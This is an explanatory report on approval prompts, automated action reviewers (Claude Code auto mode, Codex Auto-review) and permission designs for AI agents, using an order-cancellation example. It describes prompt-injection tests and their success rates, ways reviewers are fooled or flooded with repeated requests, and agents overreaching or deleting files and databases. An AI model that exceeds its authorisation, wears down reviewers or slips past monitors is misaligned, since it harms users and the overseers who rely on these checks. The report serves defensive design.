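| Chance that the reviewer catches the harm | Ask about a $10,000 loss if harm is likelier than | Ask about a $120 loss if harm is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 240 |
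| 60% | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 144 |
| 17% | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 41 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

In the refund example, whether the agent should ask for approval depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. If the agent picks the wrong order once in 100 refunds, asking is worthwhile with a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes, but not with one who catches 17%. A support team that wants to keep the approval step should first improve what the reviewer sees.

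An action can fall below the threshold and still be unsafe to run. If the database script has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing the $10,000 loss, each run has an expected loss of $5. A reviewer who catches 5% of dangerous requests removes only $0.25 of that, which is less than the interruption costs, but running the script without asking leaves the whole $5. The company should look for another protection, such as a backup or a credential that can't delete records.

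The rule also leaves out the cost of refusing a harmless request. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests and each refusal wastes $10 of work, the average cost of a question rises by about $0.30. The threshold for the database script at 17% detection would then rise from 1 in 3,400 to about 1 in 2,100.

P is the hardest number to estimate, because serious mistakes are rare. A company can start with its own records of corrected orders and refunds. It can be more certain about L, which should reflect what repair would take. If version control can restore a deleted file in a minute, L is a minute's work, even if the command looks alarming.

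### How extra questions weaken the others

The rule treats D as fixed, but each additional prompt may lower D for later prompts. A prompt that seems worthwhile on its own can therefore make the whole system less safe.

Suppose an agent makes ten risky requests a day, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss. The reviewer is asked to approve only these ten and catches 17% of the dangerous ones. Each review prevents an average loss of $0.85, so the ten reviews prevent $8.50 a day and cost $5.

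To be more careful, the company then adds 50 routine requests, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss. The reviewer answers these first. By the time the risky requests arrive, the reviewer catches only 5% of the dangerous ones, so those ten questions prevent just $2.50 of losses. Even if the reviewer catches 17% of the dangers among the routine requests, those 50 questions prevent only another $0.85. The company now pays $30 a day for 60 questions that prevent $3.35 of losses, less than half of what the original ten prevented on their own.

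The example assumes that the number of prompts causes the decline in Anthropic's figures, and that routine prompts tire people as much as risky ones do. If fatigue causes only part of the decline, protection would drop less, but the 50 routine questions would still cost $25 and prevent less than $1 in losses.

Removing prompts at random wouldn't help much either. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approval policies with a reviewer who became more likely to approve with each prompt in a session. The best policy depended on how quickly they assumed the reviewer would tire. Their main conclusion was that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter.

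For a second group in Yan's experiment, software handled eight of the 18 actions and left ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants had only three other actions to review instead of 11, yet they blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the 59.6% among people who saw every action. This suggests that cutting prompts won't by itself make people more discerning. However, even 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, so cutting them could still help over a full working day.

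A third group wrote its own standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The number of prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group blocked only 39.6% of unrequested actions. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

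It is unclear why these people approved more. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which somewhat weakens the comparison. An "ask" rule protects users only if they are willing to say no when asked, so a "never" rule is better when they already know the answer is no.

An agent can also wear a reviewer down by repeating its requests. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, flooding the reviewer with approval requests always succeeded when there were no limits on them. With limits, it succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials for most designs. The software should therefore cap repeated requests and stop the task after several refusals. It should also remember each refusal, so that an employee who has declined to cancel order 123 isn't asked again.

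These results suggest that the support agent should ask for confirmation of only a few kinds of action. Cancelling an order should be one of them while staff still correct the agent's choice of order fairly often, and the agent should ask just before the risky step, as OpenAI advises. If months of records show that the agent almost never picks the wrong order, the company could require confirmation only for expensive orders and let staff reverse mistakes on the rest.

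The company should also measure D for its own staff, since the published figures range from 5% to 60%. It can do this as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing an employee a request they should refuse and making sure that approving it has no effect. A cancellation for the wrong customer would be a fair test. Telling the employee the result afterwards may also help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work turned out. Practice may explain some of that improvement, and the study didn't involve approval prompts, so the company would have to check whether its own detection rate rises.

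## Can an automated reviewer take the person's place?

In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. On 14 August 2026, a week after publishing that result, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would also start using auto mode by default a week later.

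Anthropic was more cautious at launch, when its *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the feature a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. The safety data supporting the change of default cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for an app that sends email or books travel.

### How auto mode decides

Suppose an employee runs the support agent in auto mode, and the agent wants to call `cancel_order`.

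1. Claude Code applies the deny, ask and allow rules, but sets aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as `Bash(*)`.
2. Most file reads, and edits in the working directory, run without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which judges whether the action is safe and whether the user authorised it.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of a rule, and looks for a safer way to continue.
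5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the employee. If the employee approves the action, auto mode resumes.

In step 1, narrow allow rules still skip the classifier, so a rule that allows one script also allows any arguments the agent adds, including destructive ones. The `classifyAllShell` setting closes this gap by sending almost all shell commands to the classifier, but adds some delay.

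The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. It doesn't receive the tools' results or the agent's commentary. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the commentary could lead the classifier to treat an action as "implicitly approved" by the user, and that a tool result could contain a prompt injection. Adding both also made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

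Leaving out the results prevents the classifier from catching some mistakes. It can detect a mismatch if the employee writes "Cancel order 123" and the agent tries to cancel order 132. But if the employee writes "Cancel her lamp order", the classifier can't check the order number, because it doesn't receive the customer's list of orders.

As a second safeguard, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans the web pages, files and other tool results that the agent reads, and adds a warning when the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. The agent still receives the text. To cause harm, an injection has to mislead the agent despite any warning and lead to a tool call that the classifier accepts.

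When the agent delegates work to a subagent, the classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, then each action, then the finished work. The last review can only attach a warning to the subagent's report, since the actions have already happened.

The review can also fail to produce a verdict. Anthropic's servers now review the actions in many Claude Code sessions, and Claude Code denies any action that gets no verdict. That is the right default for a cancellation, which can usually wait.

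### What counts as permission

The classifier's rules are written in ordinary language and have four levels, which Anthropic sets out in its configuration guide.

| Level | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Always blocks | Sending confidential data to an outside service |
| Soft deny | Blocks unless one of the next two levels applies | Force-pushing, which can overwrite a project's history |
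| Allow | Makes an exception to a soft deny | Installing a package that the project already lists |
| Explicit user intent | Clears the soft denies that remain | "Force-push this branch" |

The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, which means sending data somewhere it shouldn't go. The classifier won't approve such an action even if the user asks for it, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A company can add its own hard denies, but its list must include the entry `"$defaults"`. Otherwise the list replaces the built-in rule and removes the protection against exfiltration.

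General requests don't count as explicit intent. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, and by the same reasoning "sort out this complaint" shouldn't authorise cancelling order 123.

The support agent's developer also has to consider whose words the classifier treats as the user's. If the company passes the customer's chat to the agent as user messages, a stranger who writes "Cancel order 132" may appear authorized to cancel it. If the request arrives in an email that the agent opens with a tool, the classifier doesn't see it and may block a cancellation that the customer wants. In either case, the order system should check who owns the order.

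Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "Don't cancel anything until I've checked." The classifier then blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent decides the condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the limit is lost if compaction removes the message, as happened to Yue's email agent. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

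### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI added a similar reviewer to Codex in April 2026. A second Codex agent answers the requests that would otherwise go to a person, including commands that need to leave the sandbox, blocked network requests and calls to remote tools that require approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the original agent stays in the same sandbox. The user still has to approve each application that the agent wants to operate through computer use.

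This reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier does. It receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which usually includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, so it could look up the customer's orders and detect that order 132 is the wrong one, but it might also read a prompt injection in the same results.

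After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route. It stops the turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer way forward in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those caused by three kinds of prompt injection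 attack. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers say the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they weren't serious enough.

The sandbox may account for much of the safety in this design. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), this happened most often in full access mode, without the sandbox or Auto-review. Because both protections were missing in those cases, they don't show which one would have prevented the deletions.

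OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language help page on permissions, recommends starting with "Ask for approval" rather than Auto-review for most tasks. Desktop users have to enable Auto-review in the settings.

Applications built on the Responses API or the Agents SDK don't inherit Auto-review, so `cancel_order` in OpenAI's sample code has no such reviewer, and a company that wants one has to build it. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to give a separate reviewer the exact action and only the context it needs, and to send ambiguous or high-risk cases to a person. Codex's published reviewer policy could serve as a starting point.

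### Expected mistakes in 100,000 actions

The March engineering post gives error rates for an earlier version of auto mode, whose classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. The default model is now Claude Sonnet 5, and the rules have changed. In March, auto mode blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch, which the current defaults allow.

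Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would miss 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 dangerous actions and wrongly block 99,990 × 0.004 ≈ 400 harmless ones. The table repeats the calculation with other published rates.

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed, out of 10 | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode in March, real overeager actions | 1.7 | 400 |
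| Auto mode in March, synthetic exfiltration | 0.6 | 400 |
| Auto mode in August, commands from the tester study | 1.1 | No new rate |
| Codex Auto-review in April, synthetic overeager actions | 1.0 | Up to 70 |
| Testers in Anthropic's study | 8.6 | No rate |

The rows come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which product is better. The Codex row is valid only if all ten dangerous actions request permission to leave the sandbox, because the reviewer sees only those requests. Its figure of 70 is based on treating every denial as a mistake, although some were probably correct.

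The first row is also uncertain. It is based on only 52 examples, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or roughly one to three missed actions in every ten.

At the March rates, the classifier would block about 408 actions, only about eight of them dangerous. If each block led to a prompt, a person would see roughly 48 false alarms for every real danger and would soon learn to click through them. Auto mode avoids this by returning the block to the agent, which can often finish the task another way. A wrong block then causes one retry. A session would need about 5,000 reviewed actions to reach the limit of 20 from scattered mistakes alone. A session that reaches it much sooner probably has a specific problem, such as a company server that nobody has listed as trusted.

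Anthropic could have made the reviewer stricter by using only the first of the classifier's two stages. The first stage is a fast filter that leans towards blocking, and the second is a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. In the example, it would miss 0.7 dangerous actions and block about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second stage lets through about one more dangerous action but prevents 8,100 wrong blocks.

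If a dangerous action costs $10,000 on average, that exchange is worthwhile only when a wrong block costs more than about $1.28. One retry may well cost less. But with the filter alone, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed actions and start prompting the user, which auto mode was meant to avoid. A company protecting a more expensive database might still prefer the stricter setting.

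### The August tests

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That overall figure includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks it used to miss and missed about 2% of those it used to catch. If the old miss rate on that set was also 12%, the new one would be about 7.8%, and most of the improvement would have carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

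However, the announcement doesn't give a new rate of wrong blocks, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more actions overall. Anthropic also cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

The second test measured prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several systems.

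| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% (137 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with Auto-review | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| Latest Claude models, with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in auto mode | None |

Auto mode's perfect score shows little about its classifier, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. The Codex figures are more useful, since attacks succeeded less than a third as often with Auto-review as with full access. But full access also removes the sandbox, which may explain part of the difference.

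Using the test to compare companies requires more caution. Anthropic paid for it and published it to promote its own product. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared. The test may have been harder on Claude in one respect, because its designers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model.

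The 720 attempts used only 72 different scenarios, so the true success rate for new scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as about 5%. Real attackers can also keep adjusting their methods until one works. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said succeeded 80% of the time.

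The third result comes from real work in May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and had a model grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity Anthropic examined.

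These percentages don't show how often either mode leads to harm, because they also depend on how many sessions were flagged. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode and six in each group caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally dangerous. More harmless auto sessions might be flagged simply because auto sessions run longer. The announcement doesn't give the number of sessions or the flagging rate for either mode.

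Users also weren't assigned to a mode at random. Anthropic had advised people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes carefully, so the riskiest work may have stayed in manual mode. The model that graded the sessions could also have misread what a user wanted, a known weakness of the classifier. The result fits the claim that auto mode prevents harm, but randomly assigning similar sessions to each mode would give much stronger evidence.

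### Can a model know what the user meant?

Wang and colleagues argue that people can't hand this decision over entirely. A reviewer has to judge whether an action matches the user's intent, and the request often doesn't contain enough information to do so. For example, "Fix this bug" leaves open whether the agent may change the database. A more capable model can guess better, but it can't recover a preference the user never expressed. They cite research in which letting agents ask clarifying questions improved task success by up to 74%.

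Their other main objection is that a model judge can be attacked in the same way as the agent it supervises. Developers can limit what the judge reads, but Wang and colleagues think this works only for narrow, structured decisions. They also cite evidence that models trained as judges become much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of material.

Anthropic's own analysis supports the first objection. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had permitted. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but each fix's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

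But a reviewer can notice that an instruction leaves something out without knowing what the user wants. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, and the agent can then ask the user which job they meant. The same approach would work for "Cancel her lamp order" if the customer has two orders for lamps.

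A person's approval isn't always informed either. The paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and a support employee may not know any better than the classifier which lamp the customer meant. Wang and colleagues want better prompts, with models helping people decide. This is reasonable, but most products don't have such prompts yet, and the choice today is often between a classifier and a tired employee.

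The evidence on the second objection is mixed. Trębacz and colleagues found in their tests that attackers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees. Anthropic's classifier is harder for attackers to influence because it doesn't read tool results, but a hijacked agent still writes the tool calls the classifier judges. Wang and colleagues claim that stronger models don't make the arrangement safer, but attacks on recent Claude models have low success rates, which suggests that stronger models can help, at least against familiar kinds of attack.

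The published evidence favours the classifier by a wide margin when the danger is visible in the command, such as deleting a production database. But when a choice depends on unstated facts, such as which of two orders to cancel, someone has to ask the person who knows, who for order 123 is the customer.

### Decisions to keep for a person

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, its engineers wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

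A team can follow this advice and keep auto mode, because ask rules still produce a prompt in that mode. The support team could let the classifier review routine commands and put an ask rule on `cancel_order`. Anthropic also lets organisations disable auto mode, which may be simpler for a machine used only to manage production systems.

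## What makes an authorisation boundary hold when an approval fails?

An authorisation boundary limits what an agent can do, and it holds after a mistaken approval only if the approval can't widen those limits. For example, an ask rule on `cancel_order` sends each cancellation to an employee, who will sometimes approve one by mistake. The damage then depends on what the agent's software can do. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or a prompt injection can cause any action the agent could take for its user.

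### Five places to put a limit

Suppose the company never wants the agent to refund more than $40 on order 123. It could put that limit in any of five places.

| Place | How the limit works | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | The prompt tells the model not to refund more than $40 | A model that ignores, misreads or loses the instruction |
| Harness | Code looks up the refund before running `cancel_order` and stops anything above $40 | A request through another tool that has the same credential |
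| Sandbox | The agent's computer can connect only to approved addresses | Any refund, if the order system is at an approved address |
| Credential | The token sent with the request is valid only for refunds up to $40 | A broader token that the agent can also reach |
| Order system | The system rejects larger refunds from the support agent's account | Mistakes below $40, and bugs in the order system |

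The order system is the strongest place to enforce a limit because every request arrives there, whichever tool sent it. A restricted credential also depends on the order system, which must read and apply the credential's $40 limit. If the system accepts any valid token for any operation, the limit has no effect.

A sandbox is too coarse to allow one order and block another, but it can keep the agent from reaching other tokens and systems. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that allowed writes to production during a development task. A credential that worked only on the development database would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent decided.

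### The same mistakes with two credentials

The support agent's software could hold a broad customer-service token that can view, change, cancel and refund any order, with an approval screen guarding `cancel_order`. Alternatively, it could hold a credential that expires after ten minutes and only allows it to cancel order 123 and refund up to $40.

| What goes wrong | Broad token behind an approval screen | Restricted credential |
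|---|---|---|
| The supervisor approves cancelling order 123, but the customer wanted to keep it | The order system cancels it and refunds $40 | The same |
| The supervisor approves a call that names order 132 | The order system cancels 132 | The order system refuses |
| The customer adds a $160 chair after the approval | The refund is $200 | The order system refuses, because the refund exceeds $40 |
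| The supervisor clicks "always allow" | Every later cancellation goes through | Only order 123 is at risk, for ten minutes |
| A prompt injection leads the agent to change a delivery address with an unguarded tool | The change goes through | The order system refuses |

A credential can only restrict the agent to what the company authorised. In the first row, the company authorised the wrong thing, so a credential would not stop the agent from doing it.

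The second row assumes that the order number came from a reliable source, such as the order page where the customer asked for help. If the agent instead fills in the wrong number, 132, and the supervisor approves it without noticing, the company will issue a valid credential for order 132.

The main benefit of the restricted credential is a smaller worst-case loss. If the shop has 2,000 open orders averaging $60, an agent could refund $120,000 with the broad token but only $40 with the restricted credential. Tight limits also let a company drop some of its approval prompts. If a reviewer catches 17% of mistakes and each question costs $0.50, asking about a possible $40 loss is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above about 1 in 14.

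### How an approval can issue a credential

In most products, an approval only lets the harness use a power it already has. A company can instead withhold that power until someone approves.

1. The agent asks to cancel order 123. Its standing credential can only read orders.
2. An approval service looks up the order and shows the supervisor the customer, the lamp and the $40 refund.
3. The supervisor logs in and approves. The service issues a credential that covers only those details and expires after ten minutes.
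4. The service passes the credential to the code behind `cancel_order`. The model never receives it, so a prompt injection can't persuade the model to reveal it.
5. The order system checks the credential's signature, order number, operation, amount and expiry in the same transaction as the cancellation.

Wang's approval token has similar fields, but a hook in the harness checks it. Here the order system checks the credential, so a request that bypasses the harness also fails. The approval service then needs protection, because anyone who controls it can issue credentials. The order system should therefore enforce its own limit, for example by rejecting any support refund above $100 whatever the credential allows.

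OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most screens where users decide whether an app may access an account, already works roughly this way. The user approves, an authorisation server issues a token, and the service that holds the data checks it. The token's scopes, short text labels such as `orders.read` or `orders.cancel`, define what it allows. Each provider defines its own labels, and `orders.cancel` may well cover every order the user can see. A scope has no standard field for an order number or an amount. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension, lets an application request structured permissions that could include both, but the order system still has to interpret and enforce them.

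Several proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, would adapt such tokens to agents. The September draft, IETF's *AAE* (2026), combines a list of allowed actions, limits on value and an expiry time, much like the credential for order 123. The July draft, IETF's *AAP* (2026), describes a short-lived token for one specific capability and takes the agent's identity from a verified credential, never from the agent's own input. A third draft, IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), would add the task, its constraints and any need for human oversight to OAuth tokens, and was due to expire on 6 August. All three are works in progress, so anyone building on them may have to revise their work later.

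### What the user signs in Google's payment protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed approvals for online purchases. It doesn't cover cancellations, so suppose a customer's own shopping agent is buying the $40 lamp.

In AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user authorises a purchase by signing two mandates, a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the payment. Each can be closed or open. A closed mandate names one finished purchase, while an open mandate sets conditions for a later one, such as a budget or a list of allowed payment methods.

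| | User is present | User is absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user signs | Closed mandates for this lamp at this price | Open mandates, such as "a desk lamp, at most $40", which also name the agent's key |
| What the agent signs | Nothing | Closed mandates for the lamp it chose |
| What the merchant checks | That the signed checkout is the one it offered | The same, and that the purchase meets the user's conditions |
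| What the payment side checks | That the user authorised this payment | That the payment meets the user's conditions |

In AP2, the user signs on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software without a language model. In the sample request, the user confirms one adult Holland Lop rabbit at $150, and a digest ties the payment to that checkout. The company that holds the user's payment method checks the payment mandate before releasing a payment credential, and the card network may also check the mandate. The merchant's payment processor then confirms that the credential matches the checkout. An approval in AP2 grants narrow authority, much like the supervisor's approval for order 123.

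The signatures prove what the user approved, but the agent writes the mandate from its own understanding of the request, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent reaches that understanding. If a customer who wanted a reading lamp signs for "a desk lamp, at most $40", a purchase of the wrong lamp will pass every check.

Reusing a mandate is another risk when the user is absent. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but it elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker, which might ignore the rule. The payment side should keep its own record of used mandates, since one merchant can't see what the agent bought from another.

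AP2 also does not cover delegation between agents or dispute handling. It allows one company to play several or all of the roles, and the checks are then no longer independent.

Older descriptions of AP2 can mislead because the first version had different mandates, called Intent, Cart and Payment, as the vendor FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify* explains. Another vendor, Eco, dates version 0.2 to April 2026. In July, *AP2*, a page from the website-scanning company Lumar, still described adoption as early pilots. The design is sensible, but there is little evidence yet of how it performs with real shoppers.

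### Rules that can shrink without asking

A company can write a credential for order 123 because it knows exactly what the agent should do. On a longer task, the agent may not know which tools it needs until it has read a few messages. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. A language model writes the policy for each task, and ordinary software enforces it by blocking any call that no rule allows.

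In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's own Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail and post to Slack. This adds powers, so Progent asks for approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The model proposes allowing posts only to `alice`, and Progent applies this immediately because it removes powers.
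4. One of the recent messages contains a prompt injection asking the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the injection deceives the model into proposing a rule for sending email, Progent again asks for approval.

Progent compares the sets of calls that the two policies allow. If A(P) is the set under the current policy and A(P′) the set under the proposed one, the update is automatic only when

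A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether the old policy already allowed every call the new policy allows, whatever its arguments. Lowering a refund limit from $40 to $25 passes without approval. Raising it to $100 needs approval, and so does replacing order 123 with order 124, because both changes allow calls that the old policy didn't.

On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection with simulated email, banking, travel and Slack tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. The test automatically approved every request for more permissions, so the result doesn't depend on a careful reviewer. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model writes before it reads anything an attacker could have altered. That policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%.

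No attack succeeded when a person reviewed every policy, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would reliably reject dangerous requests. The results from paid testers in Anthropic's study suggest that this assumption is optimistic. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, but we can't tell from that share how many approval requests a user would get in a day.

Progent can't stop a harmful call that its policy allows. If the policy allows `cancel_order` for order 123, Progent permits the call even if the customer wants to keep the lamp. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI (2026)*, which reviews an earlier version of Progent, points out that the guarantee depends on the quality of the policies, and that people make errors when they write them. Progent also doesn't cover clicks on a screen.

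### Capabilities and plans made in advance

In computer security, a capability is a token that gives its holder one specified power. The credential for order 123 is an example. In CaMeL, an agent design from 2025, a capability is instead metadata attached to each piece of data, recording where the data came from and who may receive it. CaMeL also prevents untrusted text from changing the agent's plan.

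Suppose an employee writes, "Read the customer's latest email. If she asks to cancel order 123, cancel it and send her a confirmation." CaMeL's planning model receives this request but not the email, and turns the request into a short program.

1. Fetch the email and store it.
2. Ask a second model, which has no tools, whether the email requests the cancellation.
3. If the answer is yes, cancel order 123.
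4. Send a confirmation to the address on the order.

If the email also contains an instruction to export the customer list, that instruction has no effect because the program has no export step. An attacker could still mislead the second model into answering "yes", and the program would cancel order 123. If the program took the confirmation address from the email instead of the order, a policy could use the capabilities to block the message, because that address has no right to the order's details.

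In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how CaMeL affects task success with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran each agent under CaMeL in systems where a lead agent delegates work to specialists. On 112 professional tasks, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. One reason is that the planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. The researchers had to add descriptions of every tool's output to get reasonable results.

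In a separate test, CaMeL reduced the average rate of successful attacks across models from 12.9% to 0.2%, but the models differed widely. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%, so on this test their users would give up a good deal of completed work for little extra safety. The test may understate CaMeL's benefit, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a real attacker can adapt. The capability policies were also switched off, so the figures measure only the effect of separating plan from data.

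The remaining attacks all crossed from one agent to another. An agent can place text from an untrusted source in a message to a second agent, which treats the whole message as its user's request. Protecting each agent with CaMeL therefore doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending trusted instructions and outside data through separate channels, with software that rejects any instruction containing tool output. No attack then succeeded, but the success rate on the 112 tasks fell by a further 3.2 points.

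### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts what software can do with each label. In FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, one label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and another lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

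trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{support, customer} ∩ {support, warehouse} = {support}

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with" here. Suppose support and the customer may read one document, and support and the warehouse may read another. Under the second line, only support may read a text that draws on both. The ancestry tracker for `report.csv` worked on the same principle, but FIDES checks the labels before every consequential call.

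Suppose `cancel_order` requires a trusted context, meaning that nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to call it. The employee's request is trusted and the customer's email isn't. Once the agent reads the email, FIDES blocks the cancellation, whether the email is an attack or a legitimate request to cancel.

FIDES gets around this by storing the email where the planning model can't read it and having a second model answer a question about it with only "yes" or "no". One word is too short to carry an attacker's instructions, so the company can allow a cancellation that depends on the answer. As with CaMeL, the answer may still be wrong.

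In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES allowed none when it enforced its policies and 21 when it didn't. The researchers had labelled every field that an AgentDojo attack targets as untrusted, so the labels were guaranteed to be right for this test. A company using FIDES has to work out for itself which fields strangers can edit.

The cost was high.

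| Tasks | Completed by an ordinary agent | Completed with FIDES and its policies |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Many banking tasks failed by design because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the stored variables, and using a stronger model, o1, raised the travel result to 68%.

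### Asking only when the labels can't settle it

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair, since a careful company wouldn't let the ordinary agent run without approvals. They count the approvals each design needs. On AgentDojo, basic labels cut that number by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES with a planner that takes the policies into account. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

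PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once, and the agent then does all ten without asking again. That saves nine interruptions, but a user who misses an instruction planted in a long email has endorsed that too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve the blocked calls, so they measured how many questions users were asked, not how well they answered.

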